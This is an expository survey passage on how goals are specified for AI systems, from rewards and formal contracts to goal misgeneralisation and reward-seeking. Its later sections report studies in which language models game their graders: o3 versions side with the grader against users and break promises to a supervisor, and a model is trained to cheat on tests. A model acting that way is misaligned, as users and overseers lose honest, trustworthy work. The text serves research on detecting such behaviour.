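Participants tended to approve specifications, even those that allowed a loss, so they were right more often than not only when the specification was valid. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Checking a specification requires searching for a plan that meets it and still fails. When the researchers reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data, they again found signs that people have more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

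Knowing formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who knew them well were just as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred the English. At least part of the difficulty is therefore in working out what a rule permits, rather than in reading the notation.

Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable by people, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. Their own participants were new to the game and had little at stake, so the 45% figure doesn't estimate how well engineers perform on a system they know. It is good evidence that precision alone doesn't make formulas easy to check.

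Nobody in these studies compared temporal logic with rewards on the same tasks, so the common claim has been neither proven nor refuted. The clear gains for people from using goals are speed and comfort.

### Rewards adjusted until they work

Engineers usually revise the numbers in a reward after training a learner and watching what it does, as Knox and colleagues found in driving research. This corrects many mistakes, but the reward may then work only with the learning algorithm and settings the engineers happened to use.

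Engineers often treat the discount factor as a setting of the algorithm, but in the corridor with 3 points for every step towards the ward, it determines whether the robot delivers. With a discount factor of 0.95, going straight to the ward earns 23.8 points and pacing forever earns 10.8, so the robot delivers and the reward looks fine. If a colleague reuses the same reward with the earlier discount factor of 0.99, the robot paces forever.

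Serena Booth, Bradley Knox and colleagues found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that even experts in reinforcement learning overfit rewards to one algorithm in this way, and that some of the experts' rewards were not valid descriptions of the task. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) conclude from the same work, in *Expectation Alignment*, that people put their ideas about how to solve a task into the reward along with what they want. A high reward for a place may therefore mean only that the designer expected the robot to pass through it.

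They propose treating a reward as evidence of the behaviour its author expected. In their account, the author has expectations, such as "reach ward 3" and "stay out of the nursery", and beliefs about the building, and she chooses a reward whose best policies would meet those expectations if the building were as she imagines it. The reward is misspecified if at least one of its best policies in the real building fails to meet them.

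Suppose an engineer wants a robot to go to the ward, but she has confused the lift that leads there with the one that leads to the waste store. If she can give points only for choosing a lift, any reward that looks right to her will send the robot to the waste store. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward of the kind that inverse reward design tries to infer. A reward for arriving on the ward would avoid the problem in this example, whichever lift goes there. But if people do reward the steps they expect, the problem can arise even when a better reward exists.

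The program works backwards from the reward to calculate which places every best policy would visit, and which places none would, in the building as the engineer imagines it. It then searches for a policy that visits all of the first group and none of the second in the real building. If there isn't one, it generates questions about particular places.

For example, the engineer may believe that the nursery is locked and so set no penalty for entering it. The nursery is actually open and offers a shortcut. In the building she imagined, no best policy goes through the nursery, so the robot keeps to the main corridor. If the corridor is blocked, the robot asks whether it has to avoid the nursery, and perhaps whether it has to use the corridor.

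In simulated grid worlds with up to 144 squares, the program asked an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the world, and its policies then met all the expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which can't ask questions, violated about one to six expectations on average. However, the simulated designer always answered correctly, and the program had an exact description of her beliefs about the world. It would be much harder to obtain such a description of an engineer's beliefs about a building.

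### A language model that designs racing rewards

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in designing rewards. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used them to write rewards for a car in a realistic racing game. They compared the resulting agents with GT Sophy, which outperforms the best human players and was trained with a reward that experts had refined over time.

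Each round has five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, receives a short description of the task and a list of the variables in the game. It writes several reward functions as program code, each a weighted sum of simpler parts.
2. From the second round on, a filter removes some of them before the expensive training begins. It tests each reward on pairs of driving clips that the system has already judged, and subtracts the share of pairs on which the reward disagrees with the judgement from the share on which it agrees. A reward that agrees on 80 pairs out of 100 scores 0.6.
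3. A learner trains on each remaining reward.
4. A second model, GPT-4.1, watches videos of the trained cars in pairs and chooses the better driver each time.
5. A person comments on the winner, and the comments go into the next round's instructions.

The best of the resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy. Earlier systems of this kind usually needed either a formula that measures success or a person to judge every agent. Here the video model's judgments replace the formula, so its criteria for good driving become part of the specification. If the model fails to detect some kind of unsporting behaviour, the search does not select against it.

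Ma and colleagues selected rewards after short training runs and then trained the final agents from scratch for five times as long, so the rewards were not overfitted to short training. But they used the same learning algorithm, car and track throughout, so they did not test whether the rewards were overfitted to those. People also still did some of the work, since one researcher wrote all the comments and the team took care to give the game's variables clear names.

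### Programs that keep the wrong promise

Flaws in a formal specification for a computer program are harder to see than a car's bad driving. Language models now write many of these specifications too. Such a specification is often a *contract*, which lists the conditions the inputs must meet and what the program guarantees about its output. A *verifier* then tries to prove that the program keeps the contract.

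A proof that a program meets its contract doesn't show that the contract is right. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the shortest list in a collection. A language model wrote a contract that required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but didn't require it to come from the collection. If the collection contains the lists [1, 2] and [3], the contract allows [9] as well as [3]. The program was correct and the verifier accepted it, but under the same contract the verifier would also have accepted a program that made up a list of the right length.

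To find out how common this is, the researchers had five language models write contracts and proofs for 762 tasks in the programming language Rust. The verifier accepted 7,081 of the results that they could evaluate. The researchers checked that each contract was not empty, gave the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs, and was provably equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% passed all three checks.

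Some of the other 57.7% are correct. About 24% of the accepted contracts were provably empty or failed on a concrete example. For another 29%, the only evidence of error was that the verifier had failed to prove them equivalent to the reference, which can happen even when they are equivalent. The researchers also picked out 61 suspicious references and judged 36 of them probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 contracts that had failed the comparison with the original turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

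Sample cases are useful but miss many errors. The verifier could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63.2% of the contracts that passed every available case.

A failed proof is just as hard to interpret in Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed all the tests for 28.0% of 164 small programming tasks. When the same model had to prove that specifications written and reviewed by experts accepted the correct examples, it succeeded for only 30.5% of them. The 28.0% score therefore mostly reflects the difficulty of the proofs, along with syntax errors in 22% of the model's specifications.

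### Specifications that copy the bug

Most such studies use correct programs, but in practice people verify programs because they don't know whether they are correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, therefore gave language models 903 incorrect C programs, each with an English description of what it should do. The models had to write a specification for each program without being told that it was wrong, and a good specification should make the verification fail.

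| Model | Specification matches the requirement, and verification fails | Specification copies the error, and verification succeeds | Specification is too weak, and verification succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 (24.6%) | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26.0%) | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 (24.3%) | 36 | 33 |

Most of the remaining specifications had invalid syntax, did not match the requirement, or could not be classified. GPT-5.5 wrote 303 that could not be classified, some of which may have been good. The researchers classified specifications automatically by running test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with their own reading of a sample. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the figures may understate what the models can do.

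The third column is the most worrying because a specification that copies the program's error hides it from the verifier. Suppose the hospital wants a warning when the robot's battery is at 20% or less, but the program gives one only below 20%. A model that reads the program may write "the warning is on if the charge is below 20%", and the verifier will prove that the program meets this specification. All three models copied the program's error more often than they wrote a specification that was too weak to expose it.

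Copying the code can also make a good program look better verified than it is. One correct program calculated the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it repeated this formula as the specification, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the requirement, which builds the figure layer by layer, it defined the number that way. This definition is closer to the requirement, but the verifier couldn't prove that it agrees with the formula. For correct programs overall, verification succeeded for 22.7% of specifications based on the code alone and 18.5% of those based on the code and the requirement.

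Having the model work out the conditions from the requirement before it saw the code did not, alone, help much with the incorrect programs. Adding rounds of revision, in which a second model judged whether the specification matched the requirement, raised the success rate from 25.0% to 29.5%.

### What a checked proof establishes

A theorem's statement is also a specification, which its proof has to meet. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of the proof. If the kernel accepts it, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, and nobody needs to read the proof to be sure of that. This saves a lot of reading when the statement takes up a few lines and the proof runs to thousands. Someone still has to read the statement, including the definitions it uses, to check that it is the theorem people had in mind.

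The few lines can be misleading, however. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement "(a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b" looks true, but for a = 2 and b = 3 the left side is 3, not 2. Dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula that is undefined in ordinary mathematics can have a definite value in Lean.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a search for such problems in five sets of theorem statements that developers use to test AI provers. The sets contain about 10,000 statements, counting all the versions in circulation. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, many of them about possible subtraction below zero or division by zero. Not every warning is an error, and the same problem can appear in several versions. In 398 cases, though, the program certified a defect, such as a statement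 with a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Half of these were *axioms* in a single benchmark. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a prover could "prove" it by citing it.

Other defects are visible only to someone who knows the original problem. One exercise asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the formal version left out the second part. In the best-known case, the AI system Aristotle found a valid but trivial proof of the formal version of Problem 124, from a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Until then, nobody had noticed that the formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask.

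Such errors can make provers look better or worse than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 statements with certified defects. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another benchmark, where some statements had been too weak, corrections lowered the provers' scores.

The guarantee also requires that the kernel checked the proof. In versions of Lean before 4.20, a bug in the software surrounding the kernel could make Lean report success for a proof that the kernel had never fully checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The bug has since been fixed, and a separate program now checks finished proofs under stricter rules.

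Language models can help find faulty statements, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 math problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

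## Whether a trained system pursues the goal it was given

Suppose the hospital's engineers got every specification right. The task planner has the formula the hospital wants, and the route learner has a reward that ranks all policies as the hospital would. The planner uses its formula every time it makes a plan, but the route learner's reward only influenced how training adjusted the policy, and the policy may contain nothing that corresponds to that reward.

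### Changing the goal after deployment

The difference shows when the goal changes. If the patients who need insulin move from ward 3 to ward 5, an engineer can change the planner's goal from "the insulin is on ward 3" to "the insulin is on ward 5", and the next plan will take the insulin there.

Suppose the route learner reaches a junction where left leads to ward 3 and right leads to ward 5. In training it earned 10 points for ward 3 and nothing for ward 5, so its estimates are 10 for left and 0 for right. It takes the turn with the higher estimate, which is left. The engineer then swaps the two rewards in the training program. The robot still turns left, because only the program that updates the estimates uses the rewards, and that program is no longer running.

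Even with learning switched back on, the robot may keep turning left. Suppose each trip moves the estimate for the chosen turn a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. The estimate for left falls to 9, then 8.1, but never reaches zero, so a robot that always chooses the turn with the higher estimate never tries turning right. If it instead turns right on every tenth trip, its preference changes only after 20 trips, when the estimates are 1.5 for left and 1.9 for right.

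Many systems fall between these two cases. Engineers can train a policy that takes the destination as an input, and a language model takes instructions in its prompt. Changing the input changes the behaviour at once, but training determined how the system responds to the input. A predictive controller with a learned terminal cost is also in between, because after a change of goal it applies the new cost within its horizon but still estimates later costs from the old goal.

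### From a correct reward to the intended goal

It is tempting to think that if the reward is correct and training succeeded, the robot must have the intended goal. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The reward ranks policies as the hospital would.
2. Training found a policy with the highest possible return in the training environment, or close to it.
3. A policy that does best in training also does best in use.
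4. A policy that does best by a reward has as its goal whatever the reward measures.

A correct reward and successful training are both hard to achieve, but even with both, it doesn't follow that the trained system pursues the goal it was given.

Suppose that during training ward 3 was the only ward with a green door. A policy of going to ward 3 and a policy of going to the green door then produced the same trajectories and the same return. If the hospital later paints ward 3's door white and a storeroom's door green, the first policy still delivers the insulin to ward 3, but the second takes it to the storeroom. The reward function would give the second policy a low score for this, so the specification is still correct, but no training episode distinguished the two policies.

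The number of such alternatives can be enormous. Suppose the policy turns left or right depending on ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible situations, and training covers 900 of them. Even if only one turn is correct in each of those 900, the policy could turn either way in each of the other 124, so 2¹²⁴ rules, or about 2 × 10³⁷, get a perfect score in training. Most of these rules are bizarre, and no ordinary training method would produce them. Which rule the policy learns therefore depends on the tendencies of the training method as well as on the reward, as it did for the person detectors with equal test loss.

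The last premise can fail even for a policy that never makes a mistake. A table that lists the best action for every position in the building would earn the highest return, but nothing in it describes a delivery. The hospital might be happy with such a table, but people ask about a system's goal mainly because they can't test it in every situation and want to predict what it will do in the ones they haven't tested. Knowing that the system scored well is a much weaker basis for those predictions than knowing that it is trying to get insulin to patients.

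### An agent that followed the wrong guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this kind of failure for any learning system. A system's goal *misgeneralises* if, in a new setting, the system still has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. Behaviour "fits" a goal if an observer could view it as performing some task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or wants anything.

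The main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres in an order that changes each episode and that it doesn't know at the start. It gains reward for visiting the right sphere next and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, there was sometimes an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and remember the order, and typically got the order right on the first try.

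The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. It still got around the obstacles well, and it received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information needed to detect the problem. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. That was also a failure to generalise, but not *goal* misgeneralisation, because the agent no longer did anything competently.

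The agent never received a reward for following anyone. However, its training also included a secondary loss for predicting the other bot's position. This loss didn't reward following either, but it may have made the bot more prominent in what the network learned, so the example is slightly less clean than one that used only a correct reward.

More varied training can prevent such failures. In a grid world from the same paper, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn no points. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. When run for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost the same as agents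 trained on 200-step episodes.

As with the stress tests for the person detector, somebody has to think of the right variations in advance. Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping several policies that fit the training data and asking a person whenever the policies disagree, but a robot that did this might ask all the time.

Many of their examples were designed to fail, so they don't show how common the problem is, and Shah and colleagues asked for more systematic work. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) has since compared agents trained on over 100 sequences of one or more tasks, using more than 250 environments unlike those used in training. It found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. If this carries over to the hospital, a bright green door is a more likely cause than a small sign. Engineers could then test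 the most conspicuous features first, though the features that stand out to them may not be the ones most salient to the network.

### Reward as a training signal

The agent with the anti-expert could observe its reward but still didn't pursue it. This fits the alignment researcher Alex Turner's 2022 position that reward is a signal that changes a system during training and is not, by default, the system's goal.

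The update rule of a common family of algorithms shows what Turner means. After a trip with return G, the training program changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

for each action a that the robot took in a state s, where α sets the size of the change. The last factor is the direction in which that action becomes more probable. The return is only a multiplier. A high return strengthens whatever led the robot to act as it did, which might be a map of the hospital or a habit of turning towards green doors. The policy can improve for years without any part of it representing G.

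Turner also objects to calling a loss function "aligned" with a goal. If someone announced a loss that was perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels, Turner would want to know what to expect as a result. In Turner's view, designers should instead describe how they want the system to think and act, and give a reason to expect that training with this loss will produce such a system. Turner would keep using "loss" for the calculation that runs during training and for the mathematical function behind it, but not for a supposed representation of the designer's goal. Turner wants anyone who uses the word for something that a system wants to minimise to explain exactly what the system cares about.

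People tend to conclude that if a loss ranks behaviours correctly, the trained system will adopt that ranking, and this complaint is right that it may not. Designers may even get a better driver by starting with a collision penalty that is too low, as in the autonomous-driving research described earlier. But the ranking still matters, because training tends to remove behaviour that scores badly. A reward that makes pacing the corridor worth more than delivering is a bad reward under any theory of how networks learn. It seems reasonable to keep calling a reward correct, as long as this describes only its ranking of policies.

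### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Turner's position allows that some systems may come to pursue reward. A *reward-seeker* is a system that reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. This differs from reward hacking, which is about what the system does rather than why. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of each without the other. The boat that circled for power-ups hacked its reward but had no concept of a reward. A language model seeks reward without hacking it if it could make its program pass by writing in the expected answers but refrains because a grader would probably notice.

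The best argument that training could produce reward-seekers starts from variety. *Physics of RL*, an essay from early 2026, develops it in a mathematical toy model, and a simplified version shows the main idea. On each attempt at a task, a model either thinks about what the grader rewards, with probability p, or relies on habits specific to that task. If the success rates are s and h, its average score is

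p × s + (1 − p) × h.

Suppose a system thinks about the grader on 1% of attempts (p), succeeds on 60% of those (s), and succeeds on 50% of the attempts where it follows its habit (h). Training adjusts each quantity in proportion to its effect on the score. That effect is 1 − p = 0.99 for the habit's success rate and p(1 − p)(s − h) = 0.00099, about a thousandth as much, for the tendency to think about the grader (measured as the log-odds of p). On a single task, the habit's success rate therefore reaches that of reward-seeking long before reward-seeking becomes common.

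Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated tasks. The model has to learn each habit separately, but if the tendency to think about the grader carries over completely from one task to another, the small pushes on it add up to 0.99, which is as strong as the push on any single habit. If p started at 0.1%, the same effect would take about 10,000 tasks. So in the essay's model too, a large enough variety of tasks can make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking.

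The result holds only if thinking about the grader gives an advantage at the start or improves quickly with practice, and transfers between tasks at least about as well as the habits do. *Physics of RL* describes several features of the model as unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into one of two kinds. In the discussion below the essay, one reader objects that reward-seeking may be an extra burden if the model needs the specific skill anyway. Another point there is that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

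Like reward-seeking, a disposition to do what the user intends would carry over from task to task. If the graders always reward what the user intends, training on varied tasks gives reward-seeking no advantage over that disposition. Reward-seeking gains its advantage on tasks where the grader is wrong, or where the grader's verdict is easier to predict than the user's wishes.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, replaces the toy model with a general framework. The framework breaks down changes in how common a model's traits are during reinforcement learning into separate training pressures that researchers can measure. The researchers tested this decomposition on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied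 training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The simplified calculation suggests a reason: if 1,000 tasks share the computing power of one, a habit that helps on only one task gets a thousandth of the practice, while a strategy that works on all of them is practised throughout training.

This framework makes the argument from variety testable, which is an improvement on comparing intuitions, but it doesn't show that any particular model seeks reward. To apply it, researchers have to decide which trait to track and recognise that trait when it occurs. Recognising it is hard when a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model give the same answers.

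### Models that side with the grader

Both kinds of model behave alike when the grader rewards what people want, so the obvious test is to make the reward conflict with what people want. Telling a model in its prompt that the grader rewards something odd doesn't work well, because capable models recognise the test. In one such case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a trap and wrote its code the way the users preferred.

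In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used further training to change what models believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what the grader and the users liked, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly likes, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

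The documents have to state both preferences. In early experiments they stated only one, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. A model whose goal is to please users could likewise infer that they want whatever the grader rewards.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. The researchers then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. Comparisons that didn't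 involve the grader changed much less, which is evidence against the explanation that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

The most striking test put honesty at stake. The model had promised a supervisor something that it could keep only by leaving its task incomplete. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
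|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader would reward. It had already broken its promise in nearly 87% of runs before it saw any documents, so believing in a ruthless grader hardly changed its behaviour. Believing in an honest grader made it much more honest, even though the documents said its developers wanted the task finished.

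The researchers also applied the method to a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This suggests that training a model to hack rewards can also make it more of a reward-seeker.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it believes about its grader, but they don't show how common this is. The main trend varied in strength between evaluations and comes from one training run of an older model, and the versions tested lacked the safety training that a released model gets. Most of the tests concern programming, where models get a lot of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one side, and in some environments the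 models often failed to recall what they had read.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. Olmo 3 may have had too little training of the relevant kind, or too little variety in it, or may be less able to reason about graders. But the result is evidence against Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, at least if that was meant to include smaller open models.

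Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic also found internal signs that Claude Fable 5 was reasoning about graders without putting this into words, and that these signs became more common over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation was helping it score well.

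So Turner's description fits the hospital's route learner, whose estimates of left and right turns cannot represent a grader. Whether large language models pursue reward has become an empirical question, and late versions of o3 often did.

The answer affects how developers should respond to bad behaviour. Varied training corrected the agents that collected too many shields, because the habit left them with fewer apples in a world without monsters. It may not correct a reward-seeker, which adapts to each new environment and scores well there too. Punishing bad behaviour has a similar weakness, because the model may learn only that graders dislike the behaviour in that kind of situation. In a 2025 study that Højmark and colleagues cite as preliminary support, training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.
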